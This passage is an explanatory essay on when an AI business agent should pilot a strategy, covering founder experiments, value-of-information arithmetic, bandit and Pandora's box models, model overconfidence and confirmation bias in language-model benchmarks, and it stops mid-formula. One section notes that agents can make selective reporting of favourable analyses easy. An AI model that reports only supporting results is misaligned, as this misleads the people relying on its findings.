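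The same caution applies to studies of firms that grow early. Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, weighed the risk that a competitor may copy a firm's idea while it waits against the risk that a firm that scales up early may commit to an idea that doesn't work. Start-ups do not announce when they begin to scale up, so the researchers used a firm's first job advertisement for a manager or salesperson as a sign that it had begun. Their data covered 6.3 million advertisements from more than 38,000 US start-ups, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup?* (2024).

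Knowledge at Wharton reports that firms that scaled up within 6 to 12 months of their founding were at least 20% more likely to fail. The link was strongest for platform companies, which connect groups of users and might seem to have the most to gain from speed. Firms that scaled early were also less likely to run A/B tests.

Lee had seen the problem as a founder, following investors' advice to outpace competitors until the company failed. The pattern fits premature commitment, but it could have other explanations. An overconfident founder might hire early and also choose a weaker idea, in which case waiting to hire would not have saved the company. Any such comparison must also account for survival, since a firm that scales up in its third year has already survived its first two.

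### Whether a theory has to come first

Teppo Felin, Alfonso Gambardella, Scott Stern and Todd Zenger objected to the lean method in "Lean Startup and the Business Model: Experimentation Revisited" (2020), arguing that quick, cheap tests steer founders towards small ideas because those are the ideas such tests can check. They said a founder first needs a theory of the problem to know which tests are worth running. The dentist agent could easily compare two subject lines or two prices. Testing whether dentists might one day hand over all their scheduling to software would be much harder, since that product doesn't exist and customers may not know whether they want it.

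A large change can also look bad in its first test. Koning and colleagues quote an engineering leader at LinkedIn who accepts that an abrupt change may lower results at first and uses further experiments to improve it. A company that dropped every change after one poor result would never make those improvements.

Nancy Bocken and Yuliya Snihur replied in "Lean Startup and the Business Model: Experimenting for Novelty and Impact" (2020) that experiments can also help firms develop new kinds of business. Koning and colleagues' finding on new products gives this some support, although counting products does not show how original they were. Another answer is to test strategies that differ in more than details. An article from the business school IESE recommends that founders "test two, choose one", though it says that really testing a strategy takes at least some commitment.

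The two sides are closer than they appear. Gambardella helped write the objection, but he also helped run the founder trials, in which the successful group wrote a theory before testing anything. Those trials therefore support combining theory with testing, and provide little evidence about cheap tests alone. Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly in a trial with entrepreneurs in Tanzania. Novelli and Spina cite that trial as evidence that combining theory with testing leads to better performance than a strictly evidence-based approach.

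A language model can easily write a fluent theory of why dentists will buy a product, and an equally fluent one for accountants. The founders' theories were useful because they led to predictions that could turn out wrong. Novelli and Spina's version of the method ends by comparing the evidence with a threshold, much like a stopping rule.

### What carries over to software agents

An agent can prepare tests faster than a founder and run more of them at once. Koning and colleagues describe how the meal-kit company Blue Apron went from one or two teams running one or two tests a quarter to at least ten tests running at any time. An agent that writes its own sales pages could work like this from the first day. But its customers will not decide any faster, and in E-Commerce Bench GPT-5.5 lost money by reordering phones before returns could arrive. The number of customers also limits how many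 tests the agent can run. With 5,000 dentists to contact, it can't run ten tests on 1,000 dentists each without sending some of them more than one offer.

Founders often know their market from working in it. In the three later trials by Camuffo and colleagues, they averaged four and a half years' experience in their industry. An agent may have read a great deal about a market, such as dentists, but have no experience of selling in it. It is unclear whether tests can make up for this lack of experience. Spina's thesis suggests that experimentation might substitute for experience, but Koning and colleagues found that start-ups with experienced managers benefited most from A/B testing, perhaps because they had better ideas to test. In the London trial, work experience made no clear difference to the effect of the training. If Koning and colleagues are right, making tests easier for an agent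 to run will help less than the founder trials might suggest.

Trained founders in London with unsettled plans were still behind after nine months, so an agent with only a month to run a shop may never make up what it loses by rethinking its strategy.

Stopping also has a different value for an agent. Many of the benefits a founder gets from quitting early come from having time for other work, such as a job. An agent whose only task is to run one business can't take other work, so it gains mainly by saving money for a better strategy.

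## Deciding whether a test is worth its cost

A pilot has to save the agent more resources than it uses. The agent can often check this by calculating the value of information, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and comparing it with the resources the pilot needs.

### The dentist campaign in numbers

The campaign costs $10,000 and returns $25,000 if the core assumption is true, so the agent gains $15,000 if it is true and loses $10,000 if it is false. Let *p* be the agent's prior, the probability it gives the assumption before any test. Running the campaign without a test then earns an average of 15,000*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 25,000*p* − 10,000 dollars. This is zero at *p* = 0.4, so without a test the agent should run the campaign if *p* is above 0.4 and drop it if *p* is below.

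Now suppose the pilot passes 90% of the time if the assumption is true and 10% of the time if it is false. An agent with a prior of 0.4 that obeys the result faces four possibilities:

- The assumption is true and the pilot passes (0.4 × 0.9 = 36%). The agent gains $15,000.
- The assumption is true and the pilot fails (4%). The agent drops a good campaign and earns nothing.
- The assumption is false and the pilot passes (0.6 × 0.1 = 6%). The agent loses $10,000.
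- The assumption is false and the pilot fails (54%). The agent drops a bad campaign and loses nothing.

The average is 0.36 × 15,000 − 0.06 × 10,000 = $4,800. Acting at once is worth $0, so the value of information is also $4,800. Subtracting the pilot's $500 cost leaves $4,300.

Following the pilot's result is the right policy here. The pilot passes in 42% of cases, and the assumption is true in 86% of those (0.36/0.42), well above the break-even point of 40%. It fails in the other 58%, and the assumption is true in only 7% of those, well below break-even.

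A perfectly accurate pilot would be worth 0.4 × $15,000 = $6,000, because the agent would run every good campaign and no bad ones. So at this prior, the agent can reject any test that costs more than $6,000, however accurate it is.

With a prior of 95%, running the campaign immediately is worth $13,750. If the agent runs a pilot first and it fails, the probability falls only to 68%, and the campaign is still worth about $7,000. The agent would go ahead after either result, so the pilot wastes $500.

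The agent can find the range of useful priors from the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A pass is nine times as likely if the strategy works as if it doesn't, and the reverse is true of a failure, so a pass multiplies the odds by nine and a failure divides them by nine. The break-even odds are 2 to 3. A pass can raise the odds to that level only if the prior is at least 0.07, and a failure can lower them to it only if the prior is at most 0.86. Outside this range, no result changes the decision. The pilot is worth its $500 in a slightly narrower range, from about 0.10 to 0.81.

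| Prior | Value of running at once | Value of piloting first | Gain from the pilot over the best choice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −$8,750 | −$500 | −$500 |
| 0.20 | −$5,000 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| 0.40 | $0 | $4,300 | $4,300 |
| 0.60 | $5,000 | $7,200 | $2,200 |
| 0.80 | $10,000 | $10,100 | $100 |
| 0.95 | $13,750 | $13,250 | −$500 |

The pilot's value depends heavily on its accuracy, which depends on its sample size and pass mark. If it passed 70% of the time when the assumption was true and 30% of the time when it was false, it would gain only $1,900 at a prior of 0.4, and would pay for itself only at priors between about 0.26 and 0.57.

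### Facts that cannot change the plan

A fact can have a large effect on profit and still not be worth finding out. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give the example of a planner choosing a candy recipe. The records contain an old price for glucose syrup. Correcting it lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so learning the price is worth nothing to the planner. Correcting the price of maltose is worth something because it changes the best recipe.

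Tang and colleagues measure the value of learning a fact by the worst-case loss from not knowing it, so their method needs no prior. An agent that has no idea how likely its assumption is to be true can use the first step of this method. It works out its best plan for each possible test result, and if the plan is always the same, it skips the test.

Current models are poor at judging which tests are worth running. Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person had facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others only sounded relevant. One model asked almost nothing. The other three uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the others. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on most of these and still learned only 37%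 of the relevant facts.

The value of one fact can also depend on the others. In a task about planning shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference on its own, but it changed the best plan once the planner knew the other missing facts. One vehicle's return deadline mattered a lot on its own but hardly at all once the planner knew the rest. An agent therefore can't always value each test separately and add up the values. For example, testing what price dentists will pay is worth little if the e-mails never get past their spam filters.

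Agents can use this kind of calculation, at least to decide whether to ask a user a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language-model agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or outperformed the best hand-tuned rules. Testing a market is harder because customers may take weeks to respond, while a user can answer in seconds.

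### Explore-then-commit: how long to compare two strategies

The dentist agent might have two strategies that look workable instead of one, such as selling to dentists and selling to accountants, and need to know how long to try each before choosing. Statisticians call this a "bandit problem", after slot machines. The agent has *n* rounds. In each round, it picks one option and receives a reward that varies by chance.

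Under the explore-then-commit rule, the agent tries each option *m* times, then uses whichever did better for all the remaining rounds. Its regret is the amount it loses on average compared with using the better option from the start. Let Δ (delta) be the gap between the two options' average rewards. If the rewards vary no more wildly than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the regret is at most

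*m*Δ + (*n* − 2*m*)Δ exp(−*m*Δ²/4)

The first term is the cost of testing, since the agent spends *m* rounds on the worse option and loses Δ each time. The second is the risk of choosing wrongly. It multiplies the number of rounds left, *n* − 2*m*, by the loss per round and by an upper limit on the probability of a wrong choice. Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, so this probability shrinks quickly as the agent runs more trials. For large *n*, a good balance between the two terms is

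*m* = (4/Δ²) ln(*n*Δ²/4)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The agent rounds *m* up to a whole number and tries each option at least once.

With a gap Δ of 0.5 and *n* = 1,000 rounds, 4/Δ² is 16 and the natural logarithm of *n*Δ²/4 = 62.5 is about 4.14. Their product is about 66.2, so the agent should try each option 67 times. Testing loses 67 × 0.5 = 33.5 units of reward, and the risk of a wrong choice adds at most 6.6, so the expected loss is at most about 40. An agent that picked an option by tossing a coin would lose 250 on average. If one unit of reward is worth $100, testing limits the expected loss to about $4,000 instead of $25,000.

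The formula is conservative because it covers many kinds of random variation. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) derives a sharper formula for rewards that follow a normal distribution exactly. In the same case, the sharper formula gives 39 trials of each option and a regret of at most about 28.

A smaller gap requires more trials, up to a point. At a gap of 0.1, the first formula gives 367 trials of each option, or almost three quarters of the rounds. Regret is then guaranteed to be at most about 47, barely better than the regret of 50 from choosing by coin toss. At a gap of 0.05, the formula gives a single trial of each, because choosing the worse option would add too little regret to justify a long comparison.

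The main difficulty is that the agent needs to know the gap to decide how long to test, but it is testing in order to measure the gap. Garivier and colleagues show that no fixed number of trials works well in general when the gap is unknown. They instead let the agent alternate between the options until the difference in average reward is large enough, given how many rounds remain.

Even in this version, an agent that has committed can't switch back if later results are poor. Garivier and colleagues prove that, over very long horizons, the best rule with separate phases has twice the regret of the best rule that keeps learning throughout. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) shows that a second round of exploring and committing can remove this extra long-run regret.

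These results assume that switching is free and that each reward arrives before the next choice. Switching is nearly free when it means e-mailing a different profession, but not when it means buying a warehouse full of stock. In E-Commerce Bench, the phone returns arrived days after the sales, which violated the second assumption.

### Pandora's box: when each check shrinks the reward

Testing can also reduce the final reward, for instance if a rival gets there first. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies this with a version of the Pandora's box puzzle. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. At each step, the agent can check a box or commit to one, which ends the game. Every check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, two checks leave 81% of the prize.

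In the main text, Ding and colleagues say the agent should commit if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise check that box. This rule is correct when two boxes are left, because a single check then reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth exactly γ. The rule can be wrong when more boxes are left.

Let *q* be the probability of the most likely box, and let *V* be the value of playing on in the best way after finding that box empty. Committing is worth *q*. Checking is worth

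γ[*q* + (1 − *q*)*V*]

because the agent pays the discount in either case, then has the prize with probability *q* and has to play on with probability 1 − *q*. To find *V*, the agent applies the same comparison to the remaining boxes, and so on down to the last box, which must contain the prize and is therefore worth 1.

Suppose γ is 0.5, one box has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each. An agent following the rule in the main text would check the first box, since 0.4 is below 0.5. If that box is empty, each of the other six has a probability of 1/6, and the recursion gives *V* = 1/6 because more checking does no better than guessing at this discount. Checking the first box is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6) = 0.25, while committing to it at once is worth 0.4, so the rule picks the worse option. The same error occurs with three boxes at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3,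 where committing is worth 0.4 and checking is worth 0.35.

The agent should commit when *q* is at least γ*V*/(1 − γ + γ*V*), the point where the two choices are equally good. In the seven-box example, this threshold is 1/7, or about 0.14. In general, the threshold equals γ when *V* is 1 and falls as *V* falls, so the rule in the main text can lead an agent to check too much but never too little. Ding and colleagues give the correct recursion in their appendix and judge their models' play against it, so the mistake does not affect their scores.

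The seven-box agent gains little from a check because it has no good alternative if the first box is empty. If it commits to the wrong box, it misses the prize but loses nothing else. The dentist agent has a better alternative because it can keep its $10,000.

The economist Martin Weitzman introduced the original puzzle in 1979. As *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes it, the searcher pays a fixed cost to open each box, and the prizes can differ in size. Weitzman's solution gives each box an index, which is the guaranteed amount that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box with that amount still available. The searcher opens boxes from the highest index down and stops when the best prize so far is worth more than every remaining index.

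The index can rank a long shot as the first option to test. Suppose a $500 pilot reveals exactly what a market would earn. Opticians would bring in either $2,000 or $4,000 with equal probability, while vets have a 10% chance of bringing in $15,000 and would otherwise bring in nothing. Opticians are worth twice as much on average, but their index is $3,000 and the vets' is $10,000. An agent that pilots vets first, and opticians only if vets would bring in nothing, earns an average of $3,250 after pilot costs, compared with $2,500 if it pilots only opticians.

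Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking it, but an agent can scale up a strategy it has never tested. In this example, it should run a pilot with vets and, if it fails, sell to opticians without a pilot, since opticians are profitable either way. That raises the average to $3,700.

Letting an agent choose an option without testing it makes the general problem much harder. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) cites a case with three boxes in which the best order for the last two depends on what the searcher finds in the first. According to *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), an agent can still get at least half of the best possible payoff by either following Weitzman's index or taking the option with the highest expected value without any test, whichever is better. In the example with vets and opticians, this gives $3,250 of the possible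 $3,700.

### When acting at once is better

A pilot may cost too much for a small campaign. If the dentist campaign cost $1,000 and returned $2,500, the same pilot would be worth at most $480 whatever the agent's prior, so running it for $500 would lose money. The pilot could still be worth running if the agent planned several such campaigns to similar dentists and could apply the result to all of them.

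Being able to undo an action has a similar effect. Suppose the agent could get back $9,000 of its $10,000 if dentists did not buy. At a prior of 0.4, running the campaign at once would then be worth $5,400. Even if a pilot failed and the probability that dentists would buy fell to 7%, the campaign would be worth about $100. The agent would run the campaign whatever the pilot's result, so it should not pay for a pilot.

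In Ding and colleagues' experiments with data files, the best policy depended on the penalty for a mistake. An agent had to read a file whose format it did not know, and could either test one feature of the format at a time or run its code to see whether it worked. When running the code carried half the penalty of a test, running it first earned about 0.07 more than testing first, on a scale from 0 to 1. When running the code carried four times the penalty of a test, testing first earned about 0.03 more. The comparison is slightly biased toward running first, because only that policy used estimates of the likely format.

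Delay can cost more than the pilot itself. With a prior of 0.6, piloting first is worth $2,200 more than running the campaign at once, but this advantage would disappear if waiting for the result cut the campaign's return by more than about 16%, from $25,000 to below $21,000. At a prior of 0.4, the return would have to fall by almost half. A deadline therefore matters more when an agent already leans towards acting than when it is undecided.

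A result can also go out of date before the agent uses it. Suppose the market might change so much during the pilot that the agent learns nothing about the new market and is back at its prior of 0.6. The campaign is still worth running at that prior, so the agent has wasted only the $500 it spent on the pilot. The pilot therefore pays for itself unless the chance of such a change exceeds about 81%. An agent selling to a seasonal market could be in this position if a year passes in 30 simulated days, as it does in Business Arena.

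The agent could also skip the separate pilot, send the first tenth of its e-mails for $1,000, and stop if few dentists buy. If these e-mails are as informative as the pilot and earn nothing when the agent stops, this plan is worth $4,220 at a prior of 0.4, which is $80 less than running a separate pilot. At a prior of 0.6, it is worth $7,280, which is $80 more.

The difference arises because the agent always pays $500 for the pilot, but loses the $1,000 only when the early results are bad. Starting the campaign is therefore better whenever bad early results are less likely than good ones, which in this example means any prior above 0.5. This holds only if the agent can stop after seeing the early results, which it can't do if it has signed a contract for the whole campaign.

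### How a bad prior spoils the calculation

This arithmetic depends on a well-calibrated prior, meaning that things the agent gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Language models tend to be too optimistic about their own success. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to predict its success on coding tasks before starting, its average estimate was 99%, but it solved 22% of them.

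An error that large would be expensive for the dentist agent. With a prior of 0.99, it would skip the pilot, and if such assumptions were true only 22% of the time, it would lose $4,500 on average. Running the pilot and following its result would earn it $1,690. Requiring the pilot would not be enough, because the agent would still put the probability at 92% after a failed pilot and go ahead. Excessive pessimism is also costly. An agent with a prior of 0.05 would drop the campaign without a test, and would give up $4,300 if the true probability were 0.4.

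Smaller errors in the prior may do no harm. Suppose the agent's prior is 0.73 and the true figure is 0.35, the same gap that Kaddour and colleagues found when GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished code. Both values fall in the range where the pilot is worth running, so the agent would run it and would drop the campaign if the pilot failed, just as an agent with an accurate prior would.

Ding and colleagues tested different priors in their file-reading task. Agents with a learned estimate of the likely format earned an average reward of 0.269, and agents told that every format was equally likely earned 0.251. Agents given estimates that put 95% probability on wrong answers earned 0.203. They still answered 94% of the questions correctly, but they made more failed attempts, which lowered their reward. A business agent that has spent its whole budget can't make another attempt, so a confident but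 wrong estimate could do it much more harm.

Waiting until the work is under way does not reliably improve the estimate. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they progressed through coding tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, models usually became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell about as much on tasks they solved as on tasks they failed.

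Past results can correct a model's confidence. Ding and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence on factual questions with how often it was right, then used the pattern to adjust its later estimates. This reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.618 to 0.029.

Training can also improve an agent's calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the final outcome of a task in a text-based household game, and the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It mostly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognizing risky tasks may be enough for deciding whether to pilot a strategy.

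Both methods need many past cases with known outcomes, which an agent starting its first business does not have. It could instead use the success rate of similar ventures as its prior. If about a third of them had worked, the $500 pilot would be worth running.

If that figure is unavailable too, the agent can start from the range of probabilities for which the pilot is worth running, 0.10 to 0.81. It then only has to judge whether it has good evidence that the probability lies outside that range.

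## Designing a test that the strategy could fail

The calculations so far assumed a pilot that passed 90% of the time if the core assumption was true and 10% of the time if it was false. A real pilot's accuracy depends on its design. As in the founders' procedure, the agent starts with its riskiest core assumption, which it can find by multiplying each assumption's chance of being false by the loss if it is false. It then looks for observations that would differ depending on whether that assumption is true, picks the one that takes the fewest resources, and writes the stopping rule before collecting any data.

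### Choosing what to test

Suppose the dentist agent sells its software for $100 instead of $250. To bring in $25,000 from 5,000 dentists, it needs 250 sales, so one dentist in 20 has to buy. If only one in 100 buys, the campaign brings in $5,000 and the agent loses $5,000. The table shows rough estimates the agent might make for its three main assumptions.

| Core assumption | Chance it is false | Loss if it is false | Chance times loss | Cheapest useful observation |
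|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dentist in 20 buys at $100 | 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 | Purchases by a small random sample |
| The e-mails get past spam filters | 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 | Messages to the agent's own accounts with several e-mail providers |
| The software can read dentists' existing records | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 | A trial import of sample files |

The purchase rate ranks first, so the agent should put the most resources into testing it. It should still run the two smaller checks before the pilot, because they make the pilot's result easier to interpret. If no dentist buys and the agent has not checked the spam filters, it can't tell whether dentists rejected the offer or never saw it.

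The probabilities are the weakest part of the table, because a planner who needs an assumption to be true may start to believe it. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes an informal exercise with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally experiment to learn how a level works, but the organizer asked them to write a complete plan first and give each step a probability. Three junior AI alignment researchers each decided that their level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption a probability of about 70%, and acted on it. When it turned out to be false, each picked another assumption and tried again. Together they made nine such predictions, all wrong, and only one researcher lowered his estimate along the way, to 60%.

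Three people playing a deliberately counterintuitive game are weak evidence about planners in general, and in a later group that included more experienced people, one participant's first plan worked. But the exercise illustrates how a planner can believe an assumption because the plan would fail without it, and an agent could make the same mistake. An agent might avoid this by estimating how likely each assumption is before building a plan on it, or by asking a copy of the model that has not seen the plan to make the estimates.

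What the agent measures matters as much as which assumption it tests. Dentists who would never pay for the software may still open the e-mail or say in a survey that it sounds useful. If they do so about as often as buyers do, these responses can't distinguish a good campaign from a bad one, however many the agent collects. Paid orders are harder to collect, but they test the core assumption directly.

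### Sample size and the stopping rule

Suppose the agent e-mails 200 dentists and sets a pass mark of six sales. If each dentist buys independently with probability *r*, the chance of exactly *k* sales is

C(200, *k*) *r*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *r*)<sup>200 − *k*</sup>

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* dentists out of 200. Adding this up for six or more sales gives the chance of passing. The table compares three pass marks and shows what the full campaign would earn at each purchase rate.

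| True purchase rate | Profit from the full campaign | Passes with 4 or more sales | Passes with 6 or more | Passes with 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$5,000 | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2% | $0 | 57% | 21% | 5% |
| 3% | $5,000 | 85% | 56% | 25% |
| 5% | $15,000 | 99% | 94% | 79% |

With a pass mark of six, the pilot distinguishes a 5% purchase rate from a 1% rate very well. If these are the only two possibilities and the agent initially gives the higher rate a 40% probability, a pass raises that probability to about 98% and a failure lowers it to about 4%. The pilot is much less useful for rates in between. For example, a campaign with a 3% rate would earn $5,000, but the agent would reject it almost half the time.

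The best pass mark depends on how much each kind of error costs. Here, dropping a good campaign gives up $15,000 and running a bad one loses $5,000, so the agent should lean towards a lower pass mark. At a prior of 0.4, a pass mark of five would earn about $110 more on average than a pass mark of six. An agent that could not afford to lose $5,000 would still have reason to choose six.

The sample size also has to fit the purchase rate. At the original price of $250, the campaign needed only one dentist in 50 to buy. If the strategy worked, a pilot of 200 e-mails would produce four sales on average and would fall short of six sales 79% of the time. With 500 e-mails, the expected number of sales is ten again. A strategy with a 2% purchase rate would then pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 0.4% rate about 2% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the 200-e-mail pilot at the higher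 purchase rate. However, at $2 an e-mail, the larger pilot would cost $1,000.

A complete stopping rule for the $100 offer could read: "Send it to 200 dentists drawn at random from the list. Count paid orders, less refunds, 14 days after the last e-mail. If there are fewer than six, do not run the campaign." Every part of this rule prevents a way of explaining away a bad result. If the agent chose the 200 dentists itself, it might pick those most likely to buy. If it had a pass mark but no limit on e-mails, any product that sells at all would eventually pass, because the agent could keep sending until the sixth sale. At a 1% sales rate, that would take 600 e-mails on average.

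To set the end date, the agent needs some idea of how long customers take to decide. If half of the buyers take more than 14 days, a product with a true rate of 5% looks like one with a rate of 2.5%, and its chance of passing falls from 94% to 38%. The agent can stop before the end date once it has six paid orders that can no longer be refunded, because nothing after that could change the result.

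The rule should also specify what the agent does after a failure. If the agent may revise the offer, the revised offer is a new strategy and needs its own pilot.

### Why testers choose tests that confirm

People often choose tests that their idea is bound to pass, even when a better test would be just as easy. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal he said whether it fitted. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might propose 8-10-12, hear "yes" and feel more confident. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so 8-10-12 would get a "yes" whether or not the guess was right. Proposing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it also gets a "yes" but doesn't fit the guess.

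*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Wason's rule-discovery experiment, only six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement, although 21 found it eventually. Those six averaged 1.79 proposals that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, while the other participants averaged 0.24. One likely reason for this pattern is that people most easily think of examples that fit the rule they already have in mind.

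Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a larger version of the task in April 2026. A model saw three numbers, then alternated between stating a guess and proposing a new set of three, for 45 rounds. Each starting set fitted four different rules, such as "all odd" and "at least one multiple of 3", any of which could be the hidden one. The eleven models tested include three Qwen3 models counted twice, once with reasoning before they answer and once without. All eleven proposed more confirming tests than disconfirming ones, with between 0.14 and 0.72 disconfirming tests for every confirming one. Depending on the model, they found the hidden rule in 6% to 73% of the 80 games.

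Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but this does not prove that their tests caused the success. When the three Qwen3 models reasoned first, they found more rules even though their ratios fell. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 23% to 34% while its ratio dropped from 0.72 to 0.19. Better guesses can evidently make up for one-sided testing, at least in a game that allows 45 tests without penalty.

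Changing the instructions gives better evidence of cause. The researchers borrowed two techniques that psychologists had used with people. In "Dual-Goal", the model has to find two rules, one for sets labeled DAX and one for sets labeled MED, where MED means everything that breaks the hidden rule. A "no" then becomes an example of one of the rules the model is looking for. In "Think-in-Opposites", the model picks a feature of an earlier example and proposes a set with the opposite feature.

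With these instructions, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the six runs in which models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about six percentage points, Dual-Goal lowered it by the same amount, and neither clearly changed the ratio. A builder should therefore check that such an instruction works with the model they are using.

Running more disconfirming tests does not always help, either. In an easier version, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them all were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-32B's ratio from 1.0 to about 2.0, but its success rate rose only from 77% to 79%.

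### Fine-tuning models to look for counterexamples

An instruction takes up space in every prompt, and a long-horizon agent may lose track of it, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to build the habit into the model. They recorded the reasoning and tests that a "teacher" model produced under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, then trained a "student" model to produce the same tests without seeing the instruction. The training data contained 72,000 tests from 1,600 games, whose hidden rules differed from those in the final evaluation.

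To see whether the habit carried over, they also used the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children. A machine turns on when certain objects are placed on it, and the player has to work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs all of them, any of them or exactly one.

| Model and training | Success in the number game | Disconfirming tests per confirming test | Success in the Blicket test |
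|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 21% | 0.15 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own instructed tests | 35% | 0.31 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen3-32B's ordinary tests | 44% | 0.22 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen3-32B's instructed tests | 59% | 0.38 | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 41% | 0.14 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own instructed tests | 64% | 0.33 | 77% |

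The small model improved most with a larger teacher. Part of that gain came from copying a better player, since learning from the larger model's ordinary tests already raised success to 44%. The cleanest result is for Qwen3-32B, which had no stronger model to copy and improved by 23 points after learning from its own instructed tests.

Qwen3-32B was also the only model whose training transferred convincingly to the Blicket test. The small model's gains there could all be due to chance. Even for Qwen3-32B, giving the original model a Think-in-Opposites instruction written for the Blicket test worked better than training it on numbers, with 86% success compared with 77%.

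The small model did improve at a different task. The researchers gave the models competition mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and allowed up to five more attempts. After all attempts, the trained Qwen3-8B had solved 60% of AIME 2025 problems, up from 33% for the original model, and 40% of a harder set, up from 30%. Qwen3-32B's gains were small and could be due to chance.

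These results are encouraging, but the tasks differ from running a business in important ways. In the mathematics task, the program marked the model's answer wrong, so the model only had to abandon it. The dentist agent has to look for evidence that its strategy is failing, and pay to get it. In the number game, tests were free and their results were always correct.

### When a confirming test can refute the guess

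Disconfirming tests work well in Wason's task partly because of the rule he chose. In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a confirming test can also refute a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule. If the guess is too narrow, as in Wason's task, every example that fits it also fits the true rule, so only an example outside the guess can reveal the error. If the guess is too broad, only an example that fits it can reveal the error. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "even numbers going up by two" can discover the mistake by proposing 1-2-3 and being told "no". When the guess and the true rule only partly overlap, either kind of test can expose the error.

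Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi took this distinction into account in *FALSIFYBENCH* (June 2026). In their game, a model sees three items, such as three kinds of vertebrate, and has up to 20 turns to find a broader category that contains them, such as animals. It proposes new items and learns whether they belong. The researchers ran 12 models on 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat found the most categories (75%), while DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extended reasoning, found 41%.

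Models that relied on confirming tests did worse. These made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, but 66% to 82% of the tests run by models without extended reasoning. Each model also refereed its own games, so wrong feedback could have caused some failures. The researchers checked a sample of the referee's answers by hand and found that its errors made no clear difference to success.

They also had a model label how each guess related to the true category at the time of each test. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow more than half the time, as the game was designed to ensure. The labels let them count the tests that really refuted a guess instead of assuming that every disconfirming test did. The share ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

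Poor guesses were also a problem. In failed games, models more often held guesses that only partly overlapped with the category, and some switched to rules that ignored meaning, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess of this kind in 92% of its failed games. An agent with such a guess needs a better idea as well as a better test, which supports the founder trials' emphasis on having a theory before testing.

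The dentist pilot is a confirming test in this sense, because the agent contacts people who should buy if the strategy is right. The strategy can still fail it, since the agent is likely to err by overestimating how many dentists want the software. Perhaps only those who own their practice do. E-mailing accountants would be a disconfirming test, and could show that the market is wider than the agent thought. That would be useful for growth, but would not protect the $10,000.

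The pilot can't refute the strategy if the agent chooses the wrong dentists. If it offers the software only to practice owners who have complained about their current system, it will probably get its six sales but learn little about the other dentists on the list. The pilot should therefore include the dentists with whom the strategy is most likely to fail, in the same proportion as the full campaign would.

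### Combining several tests

When no single piece of evidence about an assumption is decisive, an agent could easily run ten analyses and report only the two that support its plan. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents make this kind of selective reporting easier in science because they can produce endless plausible analyses. It proposes that scientists use agents mainly to search for ways a claim could fail. This is a recommendation, not an experimental result, but an earlier system shows one way to follow it.

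In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present POPPER, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. One agent proposes a measurable consequence of a hypothesis and an experiment to test it. It can read descriptions of the available data but not the data itself, so it can't pick a test whose result it already knows. Another model discards experiments that aren't relevant enough to the hypothesis. A second agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports the result as a *p*-value.

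POPPER turns each *p*-value into an "e-value", a number that measures evidence against the possibility of no effect:

*e* = *κp*<sup>*κ* − 1</sup>

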